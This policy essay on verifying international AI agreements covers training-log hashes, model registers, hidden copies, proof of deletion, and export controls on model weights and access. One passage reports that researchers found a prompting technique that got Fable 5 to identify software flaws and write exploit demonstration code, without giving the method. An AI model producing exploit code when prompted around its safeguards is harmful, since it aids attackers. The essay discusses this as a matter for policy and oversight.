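Huawei could have answered with a signed log of the training run. Each entry would contain hashes of the starting weights, the code, the data, the resulting weights and the previous entry. If the developer deposited each entry during training, it could not later rewrite the record of an early stage without changing every hash that followed. The record for the patent-drafting version could be a single entry that gives Model A's hash as its starting point.

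A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors pick saved checkpoints at random, re-run the training from one to the next, and see whether they get roughly the same weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model.

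Random checks are unlikely to catch a forger who needs to falsify only one segment of a training log. Suppose Model A's log has 1,000 equal segments. Re-running 20 of them would cost about $1.4 million in chip time but give inspectors only a 2% chance of checking the one segment in which the developer had swapped in stolen weights. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding cheap tests that cover every segment. Inspectors can look for a sudden jump in the weights, and check that each checkpoint shows signs of memorizing the data it was just trained on.

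The developer should also have to start from weights that are verifiably random. If the treaty body supplied part of the random number used to generate them, the developer could not pass off stolen weights as a fresh start. These methods have had only limited testing, and some don't suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data. They also don't work for models whose developers kept no records.

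### How sure should a state be?

A test that works well on one suspected model can produce many false matches when officials screen a whole website. Suppose someone leaks Model A, and 300 of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face descend from it. A test that finds all 300 but wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models would also flag about 29,000 of those, so only about one flagged model in a hundred would be a real descendant.

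Bin Adil and Aamir's tool raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 3%, which would mean about 80,000 false alarms across the site. They treat a false accusation as the worst error their tool can make, so it gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

If officials compared every model on the site with Model A, a threshold of p = 10^-8 would produce 0.03 false alarms on average. If the annex listed 50 originals, they would make 145 million comparisons and should expect one or two false alarms. These figures are correct only if the test's assumptions are, so officials should confirm every match with a different method.

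Even a correct match doesn't show who copied whom. Two models may resemble each other because both descend from the same public model, and a dishonest accuser could fine-tune a rival's published model and claim that its own version came first. Dated hashes would help settle which model came first. Testers could also compare both models with any public model that might be their common ancestor.

States should therefore need much less evidence to request clarification than to make an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with such a request, perhaps through a standing commission of experts, and then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks if doubts remain. One good match should be enough for the request. Before a state makes a public accusation, a neutral laboratory should reproduce the match using a test with a known false-alarm rate, and the accused state should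 have a chance to produce its training records.

This standard assumes that somebody can examine the suspect model. If a government keeps the weights on a secret server and lets nobody query the model, nobody else can run a statistical test. Its rivals would have to rely on intelligence and on employees who know which file the training started from. A treaty could also make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that a state could not avoid the lineage clause just by withholding evidence.

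## Could states declare their models and keep count of copies?

Testing whether a suspect model descends from another requires a known original for comparison. A treaty could provide one by requiring each state to declare its covered models in a register, with enough detail for inspectors to check every entry. Developers already know most of these details about their own models.

### What a declaration would contain

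A hypothetical entry for the finished version of Model A might look like this:

| Item | Entry | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A-001, with a 64-character code calculated from the file | The file |
| Size | 1 trillion parameters, 2 terabytes | The file |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Chip records and training logs |
| Parent | None (training began from random weights) | Training logs |
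| Other versions | A-002 (before safety training), A-003 (4-bit) | Their own entries |
| Stored copies | 7: one at the training site, one backup, four near customers, one at a testing laboratory | The sites |
| Running copies | At most 300 at once, on 9,600 chips | Chip and network records |
| Custodians | One named person at the developer, one at the laboratory | Access logs and interviews |
| Permitted transfers | Between the listed sites only, encrypted | Network and courier records |
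| Notice of changes | 7 days before adding a stored copy, before first use of an altered version, within 24 hours of a suspected theft | Later visits |

The entry gives an exact number of stored copies but only a maximum for running ones, because a provider starts and stops servers all day. Each running copy in this example uses four servers with eight chips each.

The patent-drafting version could have a shorter entry that names A-001 as its parent and gives its own code and custodian. One training run can produce thousands of checkpoints, too many to list separately. The developer could instead hash each checkpoint, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. To prove later that a file was among 1,024 checkpoints, the developer would need to show only that file and ten of the other hashes.

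### Committing to a file without revealing it

Nobody can work out a model's weights from their hash, so a state could simply publish the hash of Model A. But a thief could then use it to prove to a buyer that a stolen file was genuine. The state can prevent this by attaching a long random number, r, to the weights, W, before hashing them:

C = H(r, W)

The state gives the code C to the other parties and keeps r secret, so nobody else can test a file against C. The state also can't switch to a different model later, because it would need to find another file and random number that produce the same code. With a 256-bit hash, that takes about 2^128 attempts, or about ten million years on a computer that makes a trillion trillion attempts a second.

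During a visit, the state would connect its drive to a computer that both sides had examined and that had no outside connection. The computer would recalculate C and display only whether the result matched. At 2 gigabytes a second, this would take about 17 minutes.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to provide such a computer. The inspecting side could supply a small cluster while the inspected side controls what information leaves it. Alternatively, both sides could rely on Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets an agreed program process data that neither side can see. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But the hardware is not very secure yet. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

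A match proves that the drive contains the declared file, but not that the file is Model A. The developer could have declared a weaker model, or 2 terabytes of random numbers. The hash also doesn't show the model's training compute, parent or abilities. Inspectors would need to run the file, test it, and confirm that customers are using the same one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing hashes from training, testing and deployment inside protected hardware. It rates this as moderately feasible and one to four years away, but describes it as uncertain whether existing chips are secure enough.

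### The copy that nobody declared

If a state declared seven stored copies of Model A, inspectors could confirm all seven without learning whether an eighth was in a ministry safe. Finding an eighth would disprove the declaration, but no number of inspections that found only the declared copies would be enough to prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this kind of problem among the main challenges, as an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims".

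Searching for hidden copies helps only a little. Suppose other governments think there is a 20% chance that a state has hidden a copy, and that each search has a 5% chance of finding the copy if there is one. After ten independent searches that find nothing, the chance that a copy is hidden is still about 13%.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose accounting for chips, which are bulky and specialised, rather than stored data, which takes up very little space. The aim is to show that nobody is running a hidden copy on a large scale.

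Small-scale use could still be serious, because a single server could produce enough output for a team of hackers, though not for a national economy. The 4-bit version of Model A fits on eight chips, which could produce at most about 1,600 tokens a second at the speed assumed earlier. That is about 140 million tokens a day, or as much text as 1,400 books.

### Watching the chips

To check which model is running on declared chips, inspectors could use records, signed by the chips, of which model produced which output. Baker and colleagues say a limited version of this technology exists, but they doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined government. Devices attached to the network could instead record samples of the data passing between chips. They would record only samples because recording everything would fill a 1-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds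 at each connection.

The same network devices might be able to fill most of a cluster's memory with known data, such as Model A's declared weights, and check that the cluster can return it. This would leave little memory for an undeclared model. But a cluster of 10,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each has 800 terabytes of memory, so a check that missed 1% would leave 8 terabytes, enough for four full copies of Model A or 16 of the 4-bit version.

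Preventing extra copies would be better than looking for them afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers keeping the weights inside one closely monitored data centre, so that inspectors know where every copy is running. This arrangement would have to be in place before training ended and be secure even against the data centre's own government. That report also suggests, more speculatively, running one layer of the model at a monitored site and the rest elsewhere, so that no copy could run without the site. This would fail for Model A if the developer could train a replacement layer with little compute.

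### Asking the people who know

Whistleblowers are useful when a violation requires many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If n people know about a violation and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance is 94% for a secret training project involving 287 people and 3% for a secret copy known to three people.

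Baker and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that methods based on personnel are unlikely to be reliable against small-scale use of a model. They suggest a way to make whistleblowing easier. Employees would read parts of their employer's declaration on a supervised computer, and inspectors would take only a hash from the computer to confirm that they had received the same declaration that the employees read. An engineer who knew about an eighth copy of Model A would then see that the entry listed seven.

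高雅 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the European Commission has opened a confidential whistleblowing tool for people who work with AI providers. A treaty would need stronger protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including asylum, because the government receiving the complaint might be the one hiding the model.

Inspectors could also interview staff, who might contradict one another. Governments could use their own intelligence services as well. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Intelligence work does not need the suspected state's consent, but governments may be unwilling to reveal their evidence.

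| Method | What it could establish | Stated maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes in protected hardware | Whether the tested and deployed models are the same | Medium feasibility, 1–4 years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
| Keeping weights in one data centre | Where every copy is running | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
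| Records signed by chips | Which model ran on declared chips | Limited version exists, severe security problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Network devices and power sensors | Whether declared chips did large undeclared work | Unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Leads about hidden copies | High feasibility, under 1 year (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*), but effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
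| National intelligence | Leads about hidden copies, without consent | Already in use for other treaties, effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |

These assessments are more than a year old, but the more technical methods still seem to be some way from use. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. If the two governments wanted an agreement on Model A next year, they would have to rely mainly on people to verify it.

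### Proving that a model is gone

Even an honest developer could struggle to delete Model A completely. Storage systems back up files automatically, engineers copy them to other machines to investigate faults, and the testing laboratory may have its own backup. The 4-bit version would fit on some phones.

Inspectors can get good evidence about one device at a time. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting technologies that some verification schemes need. In the basic version, an inspector fills a device with random numbers and asks for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a 10-terabyte device can return them all only if it has overwritten everything else. If it had secretly kept Model A, it would have room for only 8 terabytes of random numbers.

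The device must be offline during the test, or it could send the numbers to another machine and fetch them when asked. The inspector also has to know the device's true capacity. Solid-state drives have spare capacity that users cannot see, often about 7% of the total. On a 10-terabyte device that would be 0.7 terabytes, enough to hide the 4-bit version.

An honest developer that had encrypted every stored copy from the start could make them all unusable, including backups it had forgotten, by destroying the key. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long. A rival government would have to believe that nobody had written it down, which is harder to check than whether somebody kept a 2-terabyte file.

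A certificate of deletion should therefore list the devices inspectors tested and the keys the developer says it destroyed, but should not certify that the model no longer exists.

### Registers in China and the EU

China requires generative AI services to file with the authorities if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An application that directly calls an already filed model needs only a lighter, local registration. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had filed and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so registrations more than doubled in ten months.

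Whether the lighter procedure applies depends on who runs the model. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which sells services to foreign app developers, fine-tuned and independently deployed models need the full filing. A company that ran its own patent-drafting version of a filed model would therefore have to file again, while one that sent questions to the original model would only have to register. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, add that providers of generative services must file their algorithms separately.

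Applications must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. This is a simple way to record descent, and a treaty could adopt the same rule for public services. But the Chinese register mainly tracks services. The regulator reported only one changed filing for September and October, although developers update their models often. The published totals do not count copies of weights, and the filing rule does not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

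The EU's system is closer to what a treaty would need, because it concerns the most capable models. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that providers of these models must notify the Commission's AI Office. If a provider does not, the Commission can designate the model anyway under Article 52 of the AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a laboratory's most capable model may be one of these.

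The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The public can learn less from the EU's system than from China's list. The Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

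Neither system would replace inspections. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China all rely partly on developers' own reports, and that such reports don't remove the need for external checks.

### A guide for thieves

A register of the sites where a model's weights are stored would help a thief find the weakest one. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk of attack. That precedent is only partly reassuring for weights, because a hacker can steal a file without going near the site.

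The state could hide the addresses in the same way as the weights, by giving the other parties a code calculated from each address and a random number. Without the random number, a thief could hash the address of every data centre in the country and look for matches. Inspectors would pick one of the seven codes, and the state would reveal that address and its random number. The state could not substitute a better-prepared site, and the other six addresses would stay secret. After the visit, the state could move the copy and declare a new code.

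The treaty body could also split the full list using secret sharing, so that no single official could leak it. Storing fewer copies would also help, since each one is another target for thieves.

However, secret addresses make omissions harder to notice. Other governments could compare a readable list with satellite images and ask about a missing large data centre, but they can't do this with codes. The register should probably give the addresses of large data centres openly, since they are visible in satellite images anyway, and use codes for backup stores and testing laboratories.

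## When does a model cross a border?

Under its hypothetical register entry, Model A may be transferred only between listed sites, and four of its stored copies are near customers, perhaps in four different countries. A missile transfer is easy to recognise because the missile moves from one country to another, but a developer can let foreigners use a model in at least four ways, and the weights cross a border in only two of them.

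| What the developer does | What crosses the border | Who gains a chance to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sends or carries the file abroad | The weights | The recipient |
| Stores the file on a foreign cloud server | The weights, perhaps encrypted | The cloud company and its government, if they get the key or break into a running server |
| Lets foreign staff handle the file at home | Nothing, unless they take a copy with them | The staff |
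| Answers foreign users from servers at home | Questions and answers | Nobody |

Under US export rules, storing unclassified technology on a foreign server is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end and nobody deliberately keeps it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. But anyone who knowingly gives access by handing over the key needs the same permission as for exporting the technology itself. A treaty could copy this rule for backups of Model A. It would not cover a service that runs the model, because the chips have to decrypt the weights.

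### How fast the file can leave

Model A's file is 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second line carries 10 billion bits a second, so copying the file takes 1,600 seconds, or about the 27 minutes given earlier. The 4-bit version takes 400 seconds, or under 7 minutes. A licensing officer who learned of the transfer when it began would have little time to stop it.

The developer could slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave each storage site. Answers to customers need very little capacity. If all 300 running copies in the register were at one site, they would produce at most about 1.9 million tokens a second at the chip speed assumed earlier, or about 61 megabits a second at roughly 4 bytes per token. With that limit, the full file would take three days to leave, and the thief would have to block every customer's answers during that time. A thief who could use only 1% of that capacity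 without being noticed would need about ten months, or two and a half months for the 4-bit version.

Such a limit gives a security team time to notice a large transfer, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive abroad in their luggage. Small files also get through. The 35-megabyte adapter that Hu and colleagues made for GPT-3 would leave in about five seconds, and the 32-byte key to an encrypted copy already abroad would leave almost instantly. The limit also allows customers to save the model's answers and train a student model on them. The developer has to lift the limit whenever it sends a new version to another site, and its government could order it lifted at any time. Rival states would therefore gain little reassurance unless inspectors controlled the equipment.

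### The order of 12 June 2026

When the US government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, the weights stayed on the developer's servers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

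The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review explains that Commerce relied on two provisions:

- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order nevertheless covered foreign nationals of every country, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.
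- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, and leaving its other models running.

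The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the Amazon technique was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order withdrew an ability that foreigners could still get elsewhere. However, Anthropic's claim rests on its own tests, and the government published no evidence.

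Commerce first relaxed the order for Mythos, while Fable remained unavailable to everyone. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that certain trusted partners no longer needed a licence for Mythos. His letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees.

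On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company also promised to find and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. The law firm Steptoe adds that Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government.

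Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That sounds like a licensing system for models, which Congress had not created. Fortune (2026) noted that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again, which would be a risk for investors in its planned share sale.

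On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argues that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Press reports on the case cover only the complaint. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left nothing for an injunction to stop, so the court may never decide whether the order was lawful.

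### Is an answer an export?

Under the American deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, even in conversation, has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If Model A's weights were controlled, letting an Indian engineer in San Francisco work with them would probably count as an export to India. The dispute over Fable is about whether letting the same engineer type a question into the model also counts.

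The wording of the existing rules favours Anthropic's customers. The US Commerce Department said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology to the viewer, and that potential access is not a release either. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and a Fable user rents the use of a machine much as a cloud customer does.

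The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory that saves enough of a model's answers can use them to reproduce part of the model's ability, a process called distillation. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese companies support this argument. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If object code doesn't count as a release of the source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer a release of the model.

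The comparison is good but not conclusive, because industrial-scale distillation is now much more than a theoretical possibility. Distillation would justify controls on millions of coordinated queries but not on a French accountant asking Fable about a spreadsheet, and the June order did not distinguish between the two.

Commerce could instead have argued that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled items, whoever or whatever wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes how the Law Reform Institute tested public models from four American developers. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably be subject to arms-export rules in at least one category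 of weaponry. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was correct.

On this theory, the exporter is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. It could face civil liability even if a user tricked the model. But classifying one technical document can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the reader's nationality and location, which users can falsify. The theory also fits the June order poorly, because Commerce restricted the models by name and identified no controlled answers.

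A control on the weights would have had a stronger legal basis, but it wouldn't have done what the government wanted. Rozenshtein points out that it would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault that worried the government. In January 2025, the Biden administration created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule behind the entry, and Reddie describes the entry as unenforced. Model A, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would have been below the threshold anyway.

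The US Treasury's sanctions on Russia do restrict certain cloud-based services, but under a different statute, which protects the exchange of "informational materials". The government may have been right that foreign use of a dangerous model can matter as much as foreign possession, but the critics still seem to have the better reading of the export rules as Commerce had written and explained them.

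### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill that would settle much of this argument. The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's access to an American item over a network if the person and the item are in different places and the Secretary finds that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A hosted model would probably qualify. The person need not be abroad, so the bill could cover a French student in Boston who queries a server in Virginia.

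Four senators had introduced a much narrower version the previous month. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only items on the control list, and only when people with ties to certain countries, including China, use them from outside the United States. It applies to rented computing infrastructure, such as chips that a Chinese company rents to train a model for cyberattacks. A chatbot like Fable is a finished service that runs on such infrastructure, so this version would probably not have authorised the June order. Its powers would expire after ten years.

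Rozenshtein treats the House vote as evidence that existing law does not cover foreign use of American software online, since the bill would otherwise be unnecessary. The government could answer that legislators sometimes spell out powers an agency already has. But IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the separate Cloud Security Act, introduced two weeks after the June order, also said that existing controls restrict chip sales but do not adequately cover remote access to chips.

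The House bill is pending in the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. An amendment dated 17 June on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) repeats the bill's wording, apparently so that it could pass as part of the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had done so. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes other export-control measures in the Senate package, on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment, and reports that industry has lobbied heavily against them.

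### A duty on weights or a duty on access?

A treaty could make states control transfers of weights, access to what a model can do, or both. Transfers are much easier to supervise. Model A's weights might move between sites a dozen times a year, and each move has a sender, a recipient and a file that inspectors can check against the register. But a ban on transfers alone would not stop a foreign army from using Model A through an ordinary account to plan cyberattacks.

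A duty on access would address that use, but it would involve millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies might also have to control internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign staff. Providers would do most of the enforcement. Reddie points out that they have technical expertise governments may lack, but also commercial incentives that don't always match the public interest. Other states would find it hard to check whether a provider was turning away dangerous customers or only claiming to.

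A government can also correct a mistake more easily when a provider has granted access to a model than when it has transferred the weights. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, but nobody can reliably take back weights that a foreign government has copied. A treaty should therefore require permission before any transfer of a covered model's weights, but could let providers grant access without case-by-case permission if they monitor its use and can suspend it quickly.

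The duty on access should depend on the use and the risk, not the user's nationality. Nationality makes some sense as a test in one country's export law, but the parties to a treaty are foreigners to one another, and a hacker in Texas can do as much damage with Model A as one in Toulouse. Providers could check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking or virology help, watch for bulk extraction, and apply the same rules at home and abroad. Just Security recommends a similar approach for export law, which would set the strictest expectations for the most sensitive technologies without requiring that filters never fail.

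### A foreign model in a local data centre

Suppose Model A's American developer rents servers from a Brazilian cloud company, in a data centre near São Paulo. The weights cross the border once, when the file arrives. After that, when a customer in Brazil asks the model a question, neither the question nor the answer leaves the country. A duty that applied only to access across borders would not cover these conversations, even though the model and its users would be the same if the servers were in Virginia.

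The developer holds the model, since it has the key and decides which version to run. Under the reassembly rule proposed earlier, the cloud company would not count as holding an encrypted backup. A running copy is different, because its decrypted weights are in the memory of the company's machines, inside a building that Brazilian police can enter. Protected hardware makes extraction harder, but its record is too poor to rely on against a government. The treaty should treat the developer as the holder and the cloud company as a custodian, with its own duty to secure the machines.

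Both governments should report the copy. The United States would declare Model A, its developer and the Brazilian site, while Brazil would declare the site, the cloud company and the number of chips. Nuclear inspectors compare the shipping state's records of nuclear material with the receiving state's, and the treaty body could do the same for models. If the United States declared one copy in Brazil and Brazil declared none, officials would know to ask about the Brazilian site.

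The definition of a transfer also has to cover changes of control in which no data moves. If Brazilian officials seized the servers or forced the developer to surrender the key, Brazil would gain the model months after the file arrived. A workable definition would be any event that gives a new party the practical ability to copy the weights or run them independently. The original shipment to São Paulo would need permission because it creates the risk of seizure, and Brazil would have to promise not to take the servers or demand the key. Hiring a foreign engineer with full access to the file would also count as a transfer, but using the model to answer a customer's question would not.

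The duty on access belongs to whoever approves the accounts, which would be the developer if it dealt directly with Brazilian customers. But developers also sell through other companies' platforms, as Anthropic does through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the Brazilian company resold Model A under its own brand, it would have to screen the customers. It would also have to tell the developer about suspicious patterns, because neither company could spot a large distillation campaign alone.

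Brazil would have its own concern that the American government could order the developer to switch off the São Paulo servers, as it did with Fable. Brazilian hospitals or ministries that relied on Model A might then lose it in an evening. In return for agreeing to guard the weights, Brazil might reasonably ask for notice and consultation before such an order, except in emergencies.

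## What duties remain once weights are public?

A treaty that controls transfers would require Model A's developer to get permission to send the weights to one company in Brazil. If the developer instead posted the weights on a public website, that company and everyone else could download them. Yet export law generally controls private transfers and exempts public posting.

### Why publication is exempt

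The main American export rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that counts as "published". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as anything available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website, placing it in a public library or handing it out at an open conference is enough. A dataset sent to a journal's reviewers also counts if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

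The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on common export-control lists, has almost the same exemption. Its lists exclude technology and software "in the public domain", and under an accompanying note, copyright alone does not take something out of the public domain. Members, which include Russia but not China, apply the lists through their own laws.

The exemption exists for three main reasons. A government that requires a licence to publish is censoring in advance, which American courts rarely allow. Scientists could not publish normally if they had to check the nationality of every reader. And once anyone can download a file, requiring a licence to send it to one more person is futile.

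The futility argument is strong once a model has been widely copied, but weak before its release, which a government could still prevent. The other two reasons also apply less well to weights than to research papers. A reader has to understand a virology paper to use it, while Model A's weights work for anyone who can run them.

American law already makes exceptions for two kinds of files that do something when a machine runs them. Some encryption software stays controlled after publication, and so do files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception followed a long dispute over the Liberator, a printable pistol. People downloaded its plans about 100,000 times in 2013 before the State Department had them taken down.

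### How encryption rules ended up

In November 1996, President Clinton moved most encryption software from the list of military goods to the Commerce Department's list. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) records that the government's guidance on published material did not apply to this software. An author could therefore send a printed book of encryption source code abroad, but needed a licence to post the same code online. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

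Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the US government over its export licensing rules. In 1999, a panel of a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before they could.

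Anyone in the United States may now publish encryption source code, but if the code uses non-standard cryptography, the publisher has to email the government the code's internet address. This duty to give notice is what remains of a licensing system that failed. It is easy to comply with and doesn't depend on stopping copies.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The US Commerce Department's January 2025 entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, required companies to get a licence before sending the unpublished weights of a model above the 10^26 threshold abroad, with exceptions for close allies. The department excluded published weights because it judged that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in Gomes). The rule also exempted unpublished models that were less powerful than the best published one, so each stronger open release would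 have exempted more of them.

Suppose Model A's developer had trained it with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would have needed a licence to sell the weights to one Indian hospital, but could have published them without one, making them available to anyone, including armies and criminal groups. If the department refused the licence, the developer could publish the weights instead. Most companies would not give away a model worth billions of dollars to avoid a licence, but a company with state funding might.

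Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It objected mainly to the burden on American companies and to the rule's division of countries into tiers, which mattered more for chips than for weights.

China's draft controls of 16 October 2026 would cover large-model technology that meets any of several tests, including training compute of 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking in certain assessments, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exports of open-source technology would go through simplified licensing. This suggests that a developer might need approval for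 a new release.

| What happens to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | US rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells a secret copy abroad | Licence, with exceptions for close allies | Licence, or a ban for the most sensitive models |
| The developer publishes the weights | No licence | Apparently a simplified licence |
| The developer answers foreign users from servers at home | Not covered by the entry | Not covered |
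| Someone passes on weights that are already public | No licence | Not covered |

A treaty should follow the Chinese draft in treating a first release differently from later copying.

### When does a model count as public?

The G7 (2026) agreed on non-binding definitions in Paris on 29 May. "Open Weights AI" is free of charge and comes with its weights, the code needed to run it, and a licence that lets anyone use, inspect, modify and redistribute it. If the licence restricts use, for example by country or purpose, the model is "Weights Available AI". "Open Source AI" also comes with its training code and either the training data or a detailed description of it.

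These definitions are useful for buyers but would make a poor trigger for treaty duties. If a developer published Model A with a licence that forbids its use in one small country, it would no longer be "Open Weights AI", even though people could download it just as easily. A treaty should count weights as public if the general public can get them, whatever the licence or price.

Leaks are harder to classify. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted a download link on a public forum. The American definition does not specify who has to make an item available. On a literal reading, LLaMA became "published" when the link went up, even though Meta had not agreed.

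Older official guidance supports this reading. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave the example of a researcher whose grant required the Energy Department's clearance before publication. If the researcher published without clearance, the export rules would not apply, though the breach might be punishable under other laws. A lawyer could object that this researcher was publishing his own work, whereas stolen weights remain subject to the owner's restrictions. The exemption covers only unclassified material, so weights a government had classified would stay controlled after a leak.

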